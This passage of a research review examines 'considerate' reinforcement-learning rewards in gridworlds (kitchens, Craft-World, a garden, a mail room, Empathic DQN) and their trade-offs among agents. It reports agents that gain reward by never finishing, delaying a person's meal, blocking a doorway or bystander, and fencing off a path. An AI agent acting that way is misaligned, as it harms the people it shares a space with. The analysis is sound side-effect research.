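| Self-successor | 1, 0 | 1, ∞ | 1, 1 | 1, −2 |
| Considerate | 1, 0 | 2, 0 | 1, 0 | 1, −2 |

In Salad, the agent takes ingredients from the fridge. If it leaves the door open, everything inside spoils and the next agent can't make its meal. Closing the door takes one step. Both agents have the same abilities, so both auxiliary rewards lead the first agent to close the door, whether it expects itself or another agent to come next.

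In Peanut, cooking contaminates the kitchen. One step of cleaning is enough for most cooks, but a cook with an allergy needs the kitchen disinfected, which takes two steps. Suppose the next meal takes L steps in a kitchen that is safe for the cook. The self-successor agent, which expects to return itself and has no allergy, gets a total of −1 − L if it cleans and −2 − L if it disinfects, so it cleans. The considerate agent uses the allergic cook's value function. That cook can't make the meal at all in a kitchen that has only been cleaned, which is far worse than the extra step, so the considerate agent disinfects. The self-successor agent is no better for the allergic cook than the agent that ignores everyone.

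In Salt, a tall agent cooks first and a short agent cooks next. The short agent can't cook unless the tall one puts the salt shaker back on the shelves, which takes one step. If the shaker is on the top shelf, the short agent needs an extra step to get it down. The considerate agent therefore leaves it where the short agent can get it without the extra step. A tall agent that expects to return itself has no reason to avoid the top shelf. However, the paper says only that this agent "may" put the salt there, so the short agent's extra step could result from a tie between two shelves that are equally convenient for a tall cook. If so, this result is weaker evidence than Peanut, where the wrong choice is strictly better for the agent that expects to return itself.

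In Cookies, the first agent can help the next one, which needs a hot oven. Preheating takes two steps, one to turn the oven on and one to wait. The first agent doesn't use the oven, but it can turn it on before it leaves, which takes one step and saves the next agent two. With equal weights, this is a net gain of 1. The version that counts only negative change wouldn't reward this saving, so the agent would leave the oven off. Removing the incentive to help loses this benefit, but it also has advantages, since a robot with a reason to help may turn on an oven that nobody ends up using.

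The four kitchens are good evidence on whether it matters whose abilities the auxiliary reward reflects. The two agents with auxiliary rewards differ only in their value functions, and the outcome changes in exactly those kitchens where the cooks differ. The kitchens are weaker evidence about the published future-task method. That method gives a reward of 1 for reaching a randomly chosen state of the world, whereas the self-successor agent's reward was based on the actual next meal and counted the steps. The published method would probably fail in Peanut too, because a robot that has only cleaned the kitchen can still come back and disinfect it.

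The considerate agent in the kitchen experiments also had the advantage of being certain of the next agent's value function, so it knew about the allergy before it started. Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues describe the training in *Avoiding Negative Side Effects by Considering Others*, a 2021 workshop paper that uses the same four kitchens. They first trained the other agents to obtain their value functions, then gave each acting agent 200,000 steps of Q-learning in a deterministic kitchen. They repeated each experiment ten times. An agent with the right value function and enough practice should find the considerate policy, though this leaves open what happens when the value function is wrong.

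### Where to leave the doll

A second experiment compares the three versions of C. Six agents each have their own entry point around a grid that contains a doll. Each agent's goal is to enter, play with the doll and leave through its own entry point, and each step reduces its reward by 1. Agent 1 goes first and decides where to leave the doll. The term for the other agents has weight α₂ = 10, and the value functions of all the agents are equally likely.

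| Auxiliary reward | Where agent 1 leaves the doll |
|---|---|
| None | Nowhere; it takes the doll away |
| Self-successor | At its own entry point |
| Expected return | As close as possible to most of the agents |
| Worst case | Where the distance to the furthest agent is smallest |
| Negative change only | Where it found the doll, because moving it would harm agent 6 |

The workshop paper used α₂ = 5 and found the same five outcomes, so they don't depend on one carefully chosen weight.

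A smaller example, invented for this report, shows why the versions disagree. Three people live along a corridor, at cells 0, 1 and 10, and the doll starts at cell 6. Suppose the reward term for the other agents' returns has enough weight that the effort of carrying the doll doesn't matter.

| Doll left at | Steps to reach it from cells 0, 1 and 10 | Average | Longest | Steps lost compared with the start |
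|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cell 1 | 1, 0, 9 | 3.3 | 9 | 5 |
| Cell 5 | 5, 4, 5 | 4.7 | 5 | 1 |
| Cell 6 | 6, 5, 4 | 5.0 | 6 | 0 |

The expected-return version favours putting the doll at cell 1, where the average walk is shortest, although the person at cell 10 then walks more than twice as far. The worst-case version favours cell 5. The version that counts only negative change keeps the doll at cell 6, because any move makes the walk longer for somebody.

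This last version is the closest to the usual idea of avoiding side effects, but it is not neutral between people, because it protects whatever advantage each person had when the robot arrived. Agent 6 keeps its short walk because the doll was already nearby, while the majority still have to walk farther. This hardly matters for a doll, but if a ramp stood at the wrong entrance of a building, a robot with this reward would have no reason to move it for the people who needed it.

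The self-successor agent failed in Peanut and Salt because the cooks had different bodies. In the doll example, all six agents share a goal, but the agent still leaves the doll at its own door because the agents start from different places. The problem can therefore arise even when all the robots in a building are the same model.

### Never leaving the kitchen

The considerate agent receives the term for other agents' returns only when it finishes, so it may have a reason not to finish. Suppose a robot would earn 5 for completing its meal and 0 for waiting, and the next student will need ten steps to cook, with a reward of −1 per step. If both coefficients are 1 and there is no discounting, the robot gets 5 − 10 = −5 for finishing and 0 for waiting forever. It therefore stays in the kitchen, and the student never gets to cook.

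Alamdari and colleagues acknowledge this problem and prove that it can't arise if there is no discounting, every move has a negative task reward, and at least one policy is terminating. A terminating policy reaches a terminal state with probability 1 from wherever it starts. Under these conditions, every optimal policy under the considerate reward finishes with probability 1 (Proposition 1).

The proof is by contradiction. Suppose that from some state, an optimal policy reaches a terminal state with probability below 1. With the remaining probability, it goes on forever and loses something on every step. A finite world has only finitely many rewards, so these losses can't shrink towards zero, and the total is minus infinity. A terminating policy has a finite return from every state, even with the term for the other agents' returns included, so the first policy was not optimal.

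The kitchens and the doll meet these conditions, since every step costs 1 and γ is 1. The proof never uses the details of C, so it also covers the worst-case version and the version with the minimum. It does need two things that the proposition leaves unstated or in the background:

- α₁ must be above 0. A completely selfless agent, with α₁ = 0, loses nothing by waiting, so if the others' returns are negative it does best never to finish. The robot that places no weight on its own reward is the one most likely to lock everyone out.
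- C must be finite. The paper defines value functions as real numbers, which guarantees this. But a cook who can never finish a meal loses 1 on every step forever, for a return of minus infinity. In a kitchen like Peanut, the designer therefore has to put some limit on how bad an impossible task can be.

Discounting removes the guarantee entirely. With γ = 0.99 and a reward of −1 per step, waiting forever gives a return of −1/(1 − 0.99) = −100. Finishing on the next move gives −1 + 0.99 · α₂ · C, which is better only if α₂ · C is above −100. The doll experiment uses α₂ = 10, so the robot does better by waiting forever than by handing over to an agent whose own return will be below −10.

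Subtracting V(s₀) would partly fix the version with the minimum, giving the robot min(V(s′) − V(s₀), 0) for each value function. A robot that leaves everyone as well off as before could then finish without a penalty. But a robot that had already done some damage would still have a reason to delay being penalized for it.

### If the others moved first

These experiments rule out both errors that the earlier gridworlds tested for. No other agent moves until the acting agent has finished, so it can't interfere with actions in progress. It also caused every difference between s₀ and s′, so it can't be blamed for another agent's actions. If it had stood still, the kitchen would have stayed as it was, so the starting state and the inaction baseline are the same.

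Klassen and colleagues make a similar point about their planning study. They quote Amodei and colleagues' warning about the starting-state baseline, but add that the baseline's naivety "does not stand out so much" in their setting, because classical planning assumes that nobody else acts. In 2021, Alamdari and colleagues listed the two-stage sequence as a limitation, since the real world seldom works that way, but suggested that it reasonably approximates a household robot working while the residents are out.

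Suppose the residents come home early. A person gets a reward of 10 for eating a sandwich and would normally have eaten it well before the robot finishes. There is no discounting, and α₂ is 1. The person's future return is 10 at the start and 0 after eating, because the reward is then in the past. The table gives the term for the person in the robot's reward under three comparisons.

| What the robot does | Person's future return at the end | Compared with the starting state | Compared with inaction | Whole return, compared with the starting state |
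|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lets the person eat | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Holds the sandwich back and returns it at the end | 10 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Takes the sandwich away for good | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With the starting-state comparison, the robot earns 10 by keeping the person hungry until its own work is done. This is the same interference as in the Sushi world, but here the robot delays the meal so that the person enjoys it during the period that counts. The expected-return version gives the robot the same incentive, even though that version doesn't compare the final state with any other state.

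Switching to the inaction baseline, as the earlier work would suggest, solves only half of the problem. In the default run, the person has eaten and expects no further reward, so the reference value is 0 and the robot gains nothing by withholding the sandwich. But the robot still isn't penalized for stealing it, because the person's future return is 0 whether they have eaten the sandwich or lost it to theft.

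The last column adds the person's future return to the reward they received while the robot was working, and caps the total at V(s₀), the return the person can expect from the start if the robot stands still. V(s₀) therefore already includes the meal. The robot now loses 10 by stealing the sandwich and gains nothing by delaying lunch. With discounting, it would lose a little by the delay. Counting the reward people receive while the robot works is therefore the more important fix. With that in place, the starting state can serve as the reference if the designer calculates its value for an idle robot.

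Chance would still be a problem, as it was with the visitor who sometimes knocks over a vase. If a visitor spoils the sandwich one time in ten, V(s₀) is 9. The robot's term then averages 8.1 if it stands still and 9 if it keeps the visitor out, so the robot is rewarded for interfering.

The results also depend on how the designer defines the other person's reward. In the kitchen experiments, people lose 1 per step until they finish. Suppose a person needs ten steps to make a meal, and the robot blocks the doorway for the ten steps that its own task takes. At the end the person still needs ten steps, so V(s′) and V(s₀) are both −10. If the robot had stepped aside, V(s′) would have been 0, but the minimum would still have been −10. With the starting state as the baseline, the robot therefore loses nothing by causing the delay. With the inaction baseline, the reference value is 0, because the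 person would have finished if the robot had done nothing, so the robot loses 10 by blocking the doorway.

The starting-state comparison can also penalize the robot for what other people do. If one resident breaks another's mug while the robot is cooking, the second resident's expected future return falls below its starting value and the robot loses reward. The robot would get more reward by keeping the first resident away from the mug, even if the two had agreed to throw it out. With an inaction baseline, the mug also breaks in the run where the robot does nothing, so the robot has no reason to intervene.

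### Has anyone combined the two?

In 2022 Alamdari and colleagues left other reference states to future work, and their later papers haven't examined them. In 2023 Klassen and colleagues extended the method to people who can't see everything the robot does. The robot still finishes before the person starts, though, and the initial state is the only reference state they discuss.

Their extension also shows how a robot can harm someone without limiting what that person can physically do. Its value function depends on both the true state and what the person has observed. In one experiment, the robot uses utensils and dishes from two cupboards, and the person expects to find each in its usual place. An agent without an auxiliary reward puts everything in the nearer cupboard, so a person looking for the dishes loses 7 points, or fails the task if they check only one cupboard. An agent that assumes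 the person can see everything puts it all in the cupboard that would be more convenient, and a person looking for the utensils loses 1 point. The considerate agent gives up 4 points of its own to return each item to where the person will look. In another experiment, the considerate agent walks around a sign that warns of a wet floor, while the other two agents knock the sign over and the person slips.

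*Being Considerate as a Pathway Towards Pluralistic Alignment for Agentic AI* (Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues, 2024) presents the method again as a way for an AI system to respect people with different values. It keeps the same three versions of the reward and reports no new experiment or reference state.

The nearest thing to a combination comes from a different group. For the robot that frees a person from a water vat, Tong and colleagues (2025) calculate, for each of a set of random rewards,

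Qᵢ(state of the other, a) − Qᵢ(state of the other, noop)

and add the average to the robot's reward. This compares the other agent's situation after an action with its situation after a noop, so it joins concern for others to the stepwise baseline. It has no minimum, so the robot gains by helping. With this term, the robot freed the person in 99.8 per cent of the final episodes even when the vat stood away from its route.

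But the robot learns the Qᵢ from its own experience and applies them to the other agent's position, so they are the robot's values rather than the other agent's. Tong and colleagues present this as an advantage over the considerate agent because nobody has to supply the other agent's rewards. It works for the vat because the robot can get stuck in one too. A robot that has never had an allergy would learn nothing this way about the need to disinfect a kitchen, so it would probably fail Peanut, as the self-successor agent did. The experiment also can't show whether the noop comparison avoids interference, because the trapped person never moves and nothing happens by default that the robot could prevent.

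*The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025), which is outside this line of work, uses a related definition. It defines the harm of a decision as how much higher the expected utility would have been under a default decision. This includes both required parts, a measure of how well off someone is and a default to compare it with. The paper uses the definition to study what an observer can infer from an AI system's behaviour about the harm the system expects to cause, rather than to train an agent to avoid harm.

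No published gridworld experiment appears to have combined other agents' value functions with an inaction baseline while those agents are moving. A simple first test could use the Sushi world. It would give the agent the diner's value function, count the meal when the diner eats it, and put the dish on the shortest path to the goal, so that the agent has to take a longer route to leave the diner alone.

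## How much weight others get, and what happens when they act at the same time

In the kitchen experiments, the considerate agent gave its successor's steps the same weight as its own. A designer could choose another weight, or a different one for each person who uses the kitchen. The weights matter more when several people share a space, because an agent that does a lot to help one of them can get in another's way.

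Alamdari and colleagues number the agents, with the acting agent as agent 1, and give each agent i its own caring coefficient αᵢ. The term for the others, which the acting agent earns on reaching a terminal state s′, then becomes

γ · Σ αᵢ · Uᵢ(s′), summed over every agent i

where Uᵢ(s′) is the future return that agent i can expect from s′, averaged over the value functions agent i might have. The sum includes agent 1 itself, which may come back later with another task. Each coefficient works as an exchange rate. With α₁ = 1, α₂ = 3 and no discounting, the acting agent will take up to three extra steps to save agent 2 one step.

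The 2021 preprint by Alamdari and colleagues also has a version for the person who ends up worst off, which replaces the sum with the lowest of the weighted returns αᵢ · Uᵢ(s′). In this version, the weights can have the opposite of their presumably intended effect. If two people with weights of 1 and 2 can each expect a return of 10, their weighted returns are 10 and 20, so the acting agent attends only to the person with the lower weight. If both returns are −10, the weighted returns are −10 and −20, and the agent attends to the person with the higher weight. The formula therefore suits grids where every step is penalized, but not grids where people earn positive rewards.

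### The only key to the factory

Alamdari and colleagues built Craft-World, a grid inspired by Minecraft, to see what a single weight does. An agent enters through a door at the top left, collects wood and a hammer, fetches a key, makes a box in the factory and leaves. There is only one key, which an agent can store in one of two places or take with it when it leaves. Each step reduces the agent's reward by 1. The considerate agent goes first and can also carry extra wood and a hammer to the factory for the next agent. Leaving the wood there reduces its reward by a further 12.

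The experiment trained 700 agents with α₁ fixed at 1 and α₂, the weight given to others, raised from 0 to 7 in steps of 0.01. When α₂ is 0, the agent leaves with the key, and its successor can't make a box. With a small positive weight, the agent returns the key before leaving, which lowers its own reward only slightly and helps its successor a great deal. As the weight rises, the agent leaves the key closer to its successor's entrance and eventually moves the materials too, by which point the average reward of the two agents has fallen.

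The fall follows from the formula. When both weights are 1, the considerate agent maximizes the sum of the two rewards, so no other weight can give the pair a higher total if training finds the best policy. When α₂ is above 1, the agent accepts trades that lower that total. Leaving the wood lowers the agent's own reward by at least 12, so the pair gains only if this saves the successor more than 12 steps. An agent with α₂ = 6 will leave the wood to save the successor just over two steps.

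Alamdari and colleagues also observed that, as the weight rose, the considerate agent's own reward stayed the same or fell, while its successor's stayed the same or rose. This has to happen if the agent learns the best policy for each weight. Suppose policy A is best at weight w and policy B is best at a higher weight w′. Let R be the considerate agent's own return and V its successor's:

R(A) + w · V(A) ≥ R(B) + w · V(B)

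R(B) + w′ · V(B) ≥ R(A) + w′ · V(A)

Adding the two lines and cancelling gives (w′ − w) · (V(B) − V(A)) ≥ 0, so the successor does at least as well under B. The experiment is therefore mainly a check that training worked. But the proof covers only the agent whose weight goes up, not the others in the grid.

### A fence round the garden

The garden experiment has a third agent. All three agents start at the bottom left and try to reach an exit, losing 1 per step. Agent 2 has a garden on the shortest path and loses 20 whenever someone walks through it. Agent 1, the acting agent, goes first and gives agent 3 the same weight as itself, so α₁ = α₃ = 1.

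| Weight on the garden's owner (α₂) | What agent 1 does | What happens to agent 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Crosses the garden | Its route stays open |
| 1 | Walks round the garden | Its route stays open |
| 10 | Pays 50 to build a fence | It has to take the longer path |

The numbers show when the fence becomes worth building. Suppose agent 3 would otherwise cross the garden once, and that the way round takes d extra steps. The fence spares the owner a loss of 20, which counts as 20α₂ for agent 1. It costs agent 1 the 50, and it costs agent 3 the d steps, which agent 1 counts in full. So agent 1 builds the fence when

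20α₂ > 50 + d

With a detour of four steps, this happens once α₂ exceeds 2.7. At a weight of 10, agent 1 counts a gain of 200 against a loss of 54. The unweighted total for the three agents is a loss of 34, since the fence loses them 54 and saves only 20.

Agent 1 blocks agent 3 even though it gives agent 3 as much weight as itself. To keep the path open while α₂ is 10, the designer would have to raise α₃ above 37.5 (150/4). So a weight that seems adequate on its own may do little to protect an agent when another agent's weight is much higher.

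This is the clearest case in these experiments of an agent obstructing one party out of consideration for another. In the Sushi world, the agent took the dish because its penalty mistakenly counted the diner's meal as the agent's own effect. Agent 1 would build the fence even if it knew exactly who tramples what, because it gets more reward when the owner is happier, and stopping agent 3 makes the owner happier.

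If the reward counted only negative change, agent 1 would probably leave the path open. If agent 1 does nothing, agent 3 crosses the garden and the owner loses 20, so the owner's return from the starting state is already −20. A fence would raise it to 0, but the minimum caps agent 1's credit for this improvement at zero, while agent 3's detour still counts as a loss. Agent 1 would still walk round the garden, because a second crossing would reduce the owner's return to −40. Alamdari and colleagues used the version without this cap.

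The formula doesn't settle whether the fence is wrong, because it doesn't record who has a right to use the path. Many people would want the fence if agent 3 were a trespasser, but not if the garden lay across a public footpath, and the rewards could be identical in both cases.

### Who can reach the mail room

An alternative reward asks only whether other people can still do certain things. It uses options, a standard idea in reinforcement learning. An option is a skill with three parts: a set of states in which someone can begin it, a policy to follow, and a rule for when to stop. The acting agent needs only the first part. When it reaches a terminal state s′, it earns its task reward and

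γ · α₂ · Σ P(I) · [1 if s′ is in I, otherwise 0], summed over every starting set I

P(I) is the probability that the next person will want the option with starting set I. The agent therefore earns α₂ times the probability that the next person can begin the option they want.

In the experiment by Alamdari and colleagues, the acting agent uses a key to collect a package from a mail room, then has to leave the key in one of three places. Five other agents are equally likely to want a package later. Only agents C and D can enter Room 1, while A, B, C and D can enter Room 2. Everyone can use the common area.

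| Weight α₂ | Where the agent leaves the key | Others who can reach it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Room 1 | 40% |
| 5 | Room 2 | 80% |
| 25 | Common area | 100% |

Each step carries a penalty of 1, so we can roughly estimate from these choices how far the agent had to walk. Moving the key from Room 1 to Room 2 raises the probability by 0.4. At a weight of 5, this offsets the penalty for two steps, so Room 2 can be at most two steps further. At a weight of 1, it offsets less than half a step, and the agent chooses Room 1, the nearest place. A weight of 1 therefore changes nothing in this grid, although in Craft-World it was enough to get the key returned.

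Agent E can use only the common area, and gets access only at the highest weight. Letting E in adds 0.2 to the probability, which equals five steps' worth of reward when α₂ is 25. If E were one of fifty possible visitors, and the only one unable to enter Room 2, letting E in would add only half a step's worth at the same weight. The reward therefore gives less protection to a person who needs an accommodation as the number of people who don't need one grows.

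The reward also doesn't depend on how hard a task is once someone can begin it. Alamdari and colleagues propose a variant that multiplies each term by the value function for the option. But if people receive a reward of −1 per step, an available task that takes ten steps contributes −10 to the sum, while a blocked task contributes 0, so the agent would get more reward by locking the mail room. To prevent this, a designer would have to give each completed task a large enough positive reward.

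Weights can also be negative. Alamdari and colleagues suggest that an agent might give a negative weight to a deer's option of eating vegetables, and build a fence to prevent it. They acknowledge that someone could also use negative weights to make an agent harm people on purpose.

### Two agents and one key

So far, each agent has finished before the next one starts. In the 2021 preprint, Alamdari and colleagues also tested agents that act at the same time, an experiment that the 2022 paper leaves out. They were concerned about an agent that picks up a tool, finishes with it and then carries it around for the rest of its shift while others wait. A reward that arrives only at the end can miss this, so they give the considerate agent a share of everyone's reward at every step:

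r(s, a, s′) = α₁ · r₁(s, a, s′) + Σ αᵢ · rᵢ(s, a, s′), summed over every other agent i

Here rᵢ is agent i's likely reward on that step, averaged over the reward functions it might have. The designer no longer has to supply value functions, because the considerate agent learns what the others will do by acting alongside them. But the considerate agent has to keep collecting reward until everyone has finished, because if it stopped when it left with the key, most of the harm would come too late to affect its reward.

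The test uses the Craft-World map without the option of carrying extra materials. Both agents start at the top left, near the key. The other agent follows a fixed policy. It looks for the key if it is available, then the hammer, then the wood. Once it has all three, it makes its box, returns the key to the storage place near the bottom right and leaves. If it has the hammer and the wood but the key is missing, it waits at that storage place for the considerate agent to bring the key back.

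| Weight α₂ | What the considerate agent does | Its own reward | Other agent's reward | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1/90 | Leaves with the key | −24 | −123 | −147 |
| Between 1/90 and 1 | Uses the key first and returns it | −25 | −33 | −58 |
| Above 1 | Lets the other agent use the key first | −33 | −25 | −58 |

The switching points follow from the rewards. Returning the key is better than leaving with it when

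−25 − 33α₂ > −24 − 123α₂

which simplifies to 90α₂ > 1. Letting the other agent go first is better than going first and returning the key when

−33 − 25α₂ > −25 − 33α₂

which simplifies to 8α₂ > 8. At a weight of exactly 1, the two courteous policies tie.

The figure of 1/90 is small, but it depends on how the designer scored failure. The other agent's −123 includes a penalty of 100 for being unable to finish. If that penalty were 10 and nothing else changed, the other agent would get −33 whether or not the considerate agent returned the key, so no weight, however large, would give the considerate agent a reason to return it.

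At the other switching point, the considerate agent gives up eight steps to save the other agent eight. The total stays at −58, so a weight above 1 only changes who waits. The other agent in this grid always brings the key back, so waiting is safe and this part of the experiment doesn't test one-sided consideration. If the other agent kept the key, the considerate agent could wait forever without making its box.

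Sharing the grid also made learning harder. Each of the three agents in this test trained for 10 million steps, compared with 700,000 for each agent in the sequential version of Craft-World, even though the simultaneous version had fewer things to carry.

### Credit for what other people do

The simultaneous reward credits the considerate agent with everything that happens to the others, whoever caused it. This sounds like misattribution, but much of it is harmless. Suppose the other agent's return is c + h(π), where c is the part that the considerate agent can't influence and h(π) depends on its policy π. Its total return is then

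R(π) + α₂ · h(π) + α₂ · c

The last term is the same for every policy, so it can't affect which one is best. In Craft-World, the other agent needs at least 25 steps whatever happens. Leaving those steps out would change its three rewards to −98, −8 and 0, but the switching points would still be 1/90 and 1.

A problem arises when the considerate agent can influence what a third party does. Suppose, in an invented extension of Craft-World, that a third agent is about to borrow the other agent's hammer, which would delay the other agent by ten steps and save the borrower six. The considerate agent can prevent this by spending one step to shut the toolshed. If it gives everyone a weight of 1, it gains 10 − 6 − 1 = 3 by doing so, even if the other two agents had agreed on the loan.

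Unequal weights can give a robot a reason to interfere even when the group gains nothing. For example, two people want the last sandwich, and each would get 10 points from eating it. If the robot gives them weights of 2 and 1, it earns 20 points when the person with the higher weight eats it and 10 when the other does. It therefore has a reason to hold back the person with the lower weight, even if that person got there first.

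Capping each person's total reward at what they would have received if the agent had stood idle, as in the returning residents example, would help here too. In the hammer example, the delay is already part of the other agent's default, so preventing it earns nothing, while the borrower's loss of six steps still counts. The considerate agent therefore leaves the toolshed open. The cap would probably not change the Craft-World results. An idle agent wouldn't delay the other agent, so the other agent's default return would be −25, which is the best it gets in any row. But the cap would also remove any reason to stop a thief.

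### Bystanders, and agents that all learn

*When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (Yang, Cakmak and colleagues, 2025) uses a larger set of gridworlds, in which one person's weight is zero and everyone moves at once. A user, a bystander and an assistant share random five-by-five boards. The user and the bystander each walk to a goal, earn a reward of 1 and get a new goal elsewhere. The assistant learns to help the user by moving boxes, and its reward does not depend on how the bystander does.

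They measured harm to the bystander as a loss of empowerment, calculated here as how much information a person's next three actions carry about where things will end up. The assistant disempowers the bystander if the bystander's total empowerment over the run is lower than it would be with an assistant that acts at random. The table gives the percentage of 100 boards on which each type of assistant did this.

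| What the assistant can do | Assistant that maximizes the user's empowerment | Assistant that infers the user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push adjacent boxes | 43% | 49% |
| Push and pull adjacent boxes | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

In the most extreme case, the assistant froze the bystander whenever it tried to move near the user. Yang and colleagues suspect that the goal-inferring assistant treats the bystander's movements as noise that obscures what the user wants. The other assistant calculates the user's empowerment as if the bystander moved at random, so it already accounts for these movements and has less reason to stop them.

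The 96 per cent is strong evidence that ignoring a bystander can lead to blocking. The other figures are harder to interpret, partly because the study counts any drop, however small, and partly because it compares the assistant with a random one. On one board, the bystander starts trapped in a corner behind a box, and the assistant leaves the box where it is. A random assistant would sometimes move it, so the study counts this as disempowerment. If the comparison were with an assistant that does nothing, the same behaviour would count as no effect.

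In a preliminary test, Yang and colleagues gave the user's and the bystander's empowerment equal weight. On the 106 boards where the original assistant disempowered the bystander, the new objective raised the bystander's empowerment in 52 per cent of cases and made no significant difference in the rest. However, the user earned significantly less reward. They note that there is no ground truth about whom to prioritize, and that the assistant would need to know what actions each bystander can take.

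All these experiments have a single learner. When every agent learns, the weight needed for good behaviour also depends on what the others are learning. In *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas*, Willis, Du and colleagues (2025) had each agent keep a share s of its reward and divide the rest equally among the others. With n agents, each agent then gives another agent's reward (1 − s)/((n − 1) · s) times the weight of its own. They started with selfish agents and lowered s in stages to find the largest share that still led the group to cooperate.

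In one of their games with seven agents, the group's average reward was 295 when each agent weighted another agent's reward a third as much as its own, and 540 when the weight was two fifths. Higher weights did not improve it further. Two fifths is far above the 1/90 that was enough in Craft-World, where one agent only had to return a key to a partner that already cooperated. *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation* (2026) varies both a fairness coefficient and a selfishness coefficient in similar games. With two agents, lower fairness coefficients led to more equal outcomes in a game about cleaning up a shared resource.

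### No common scale

A caring coefficient has a clear meaning only if everyone's reward uses the same unit. In Craft-World the unit is a step, but the −20 for a trampled garden is a judgement about how many steps a garden is worth. Alamdari and colleagues list this as a limitation in both versions of their paper. They suggest that a designer could use the coefficients to correct for different scales, but say the right values may be hard to find.

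Alamdari, Ebadian and Procaccia (2024) point out in *Policy Aggregation* that doubling someone's reward function doesn't change which policy is best for them, so their behaviour can't reveal which function is the true one. But the doubling can change which policy is best for a group. In the simultaneous Craft-World, doubling the other agent's rewards would halve the switching points to 1/180 and 1/2. A considerate agent with α₂ = 0.8 would then let the other agent use the key first, even though neither agent's wishes had changed.

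*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) explains that researchers often justify adding up weighted utilities by appealing to a theorem by the economist John Harsanyi. According to the theorem, if an AI system obeys the standard axioms for choosing under uncertainty and respects any preference that everyone shares, its utility function must be a weighted sum of individual utilities. The theorem supports the form of the considerate reward but doesn't determine the weights.

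One remedy is to rescale each person's returns so that the worst possible policy scores 0 and the best scores 1. *Justifications of Welfare Guarantees under Normalized Utilities* (2019) notes that this also stops people from gaining influence by reporting enormous utilities. However, rescaling erases real differences in how much is at stake. If a short detour is the worst agent 1 can do to agent 3, the detour counts as a full unit. Each crossing of the garden counts as only half a unit, because two crossings are the worst that can happen to the owner.

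Nash welfare multiplies agents' returns instead of adding them. This makes the scale of each agent's returns irrelevant, since doubling one agent's returns doubles every product and leaves the ranking of outcomes unchanged. But it requires positive numbers. In the simultaneous Craft-World, the selfish outcome gives −24 × −123 = 2,952 and the courteous ones give −25 × −33 = 825, so the product would favour leaving with the key. The designer would first have to choose a zero point for each agent, which is another way of comparing them. Empathic DQN estimates another agent's value by putting the acting agent in its place, so in effect it measures everyone on the acting agent's scale.

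Alamdari, Ebadian and Procaccia use a voting approach instead. For each person, they calculate the share of all possible policies that the person would like less than a given policy. Their max-quantile rule picks the policy whose lowest share across people is highest. They prove that there is always a policy that each person prefers to at least 1/e, or about 37 per cent, of the alternatives. Rescaling a person's rewards doesn't change these shares.

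The researchers tested the idea on five warehouses and an inspector who can monitor only one at a time. In one scenario, five people each care about a different warehouse, and the researchers multiplied each person's losses by a random factor. The policy with the highest total reward got it by almost ignoring one person. It scored 0.44 on the Gini index, where 0 means that everyone does equally well. Maximizing the return of the worst-off person gave 0.29, and the max-quantile rule gave 0.02. This is good evidence that arbitrary scales can distort a sum. But ranks also leave out how much people care, so a visitor who would fall seriously ill in a dirty kitchen may get no more weight than one who would have to walk an extra step.

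### Taking turns

No fixed weight in the Craft-World reward would make the two agents take turns with the key. The considerate agent always goes first if the weight is below 1 and always waits if it is above 1, so the same agent would lose eight steps every time they met.

In *Remembering to Be Fair*, Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2023) explain why an agent needs memory to act fairly. If it hands out 24 doughnuts to three children who eat them immediately, the current state doesn't show who has had the most, so the agent can't choose the next child fairly without keeping count. Fairness also depends on timing. If two countries each receive 40,000 vaccines over four months, their totals are equal even if one country gets all of its doses in the first two months. The study therefore lets a designer score fairness at chosen points, such as every month, instead of only at the end.

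*Pluralistic Alignment Over Time* (Klassen, Alamdari and McIlraith, 2024) applies the same scheme to an assistant that books restaurants for five friends with different tastes. After every ten dinners, it counts how often each friend has had their preferred type of food so far, and the score is the product of all these counts. If any friend has not yet had a preferred meal at one of these counts, the whole score is zero. Keeping one friend waiting for a long time therefore lowers the score, even if the assistant makes up for it later.

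Keeping a full history becomes impractical over a long run. *Past-Discounting is Key for Learning Markovian Fairness with Long Horizons* (2025) proposes giving older events less weight, which keeps the memory bounded however long the agent runs. With this memory, an agent that gave way yesterday would have a stronger claim to the key today than one that gave way a year ago.

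## How the agent estimates what matters to others

A considerate agent can weigh a garden against a detour only because its designer has supplied the value functions of everyone affected. Outside a gridworld, nobody can give a robot those functions. The robot could instead apply its own values to another agent's position, or infer what people know and use that to predict what they will do. It could also ignore people's goals and protect their ability to influence what happens next. Each approach can fail, often without lowering the robot's reward.

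### Trading places with a cat

*Towards Empathic Deep Q-Learning* (Bussmann, Heinerman and Lehman, 2019) turns the golden rule, "treat others as you would like them to treat you", into a learning algorithm. A deep Q-network, or DQN, does Q-learning with a neural network instead of a table of values. The paper's version, Empathic DQN, trains two networks. The first learns Q, the return the robot can expect for itself, in the usual way. The second learns Q_emp, which also includes the other agent's prospects, and the robot takes the action with the highest Q_emp.

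After each move, the robot observes its reward r and the new state s′, and updates Q. The program then constructs a swapped state, identical to s′ except that the robot and the other agent have exchanged places. The highest Q in the swapped state serves as an estimate of how well off the other agent is. Finally, the program moves Q_emp towards

w · [r + γ · (highest Q in s′)] + (1 − w) · γ · (highest Q in the swapped state)

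The selfishness weight w runs from 0 to 1. With w = 1 the robot is an ordinary DQN, and with w = 0.5 it counts the other agent's prospects as much as its own. The other agent's caring coefficient is (1 − w)/w times the robot's own, so at w = 0.25 the other agent counts three times as much as the robot.

In the first experiment, a robot shares a room with a cat that wanders at random. The robot earns a reward of 1 for each step it is still working, for up to 500 steps. When the two collide, whichever was above or to the right harms the other. The episode ends if the robot is harmed, but if the cat is harmed, it just leaves the room. The cat is the only danger to the robot, so a selfish robot benefits from getting rid of it.

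Bussmann and colleagues averaged the results of five runs for each weight. The less selfish robots harmed the cat less often, but they survived for fewer steps and learned more slowly, because the cat stayed in the room as a threat. They eventually learned to survive without harming it.

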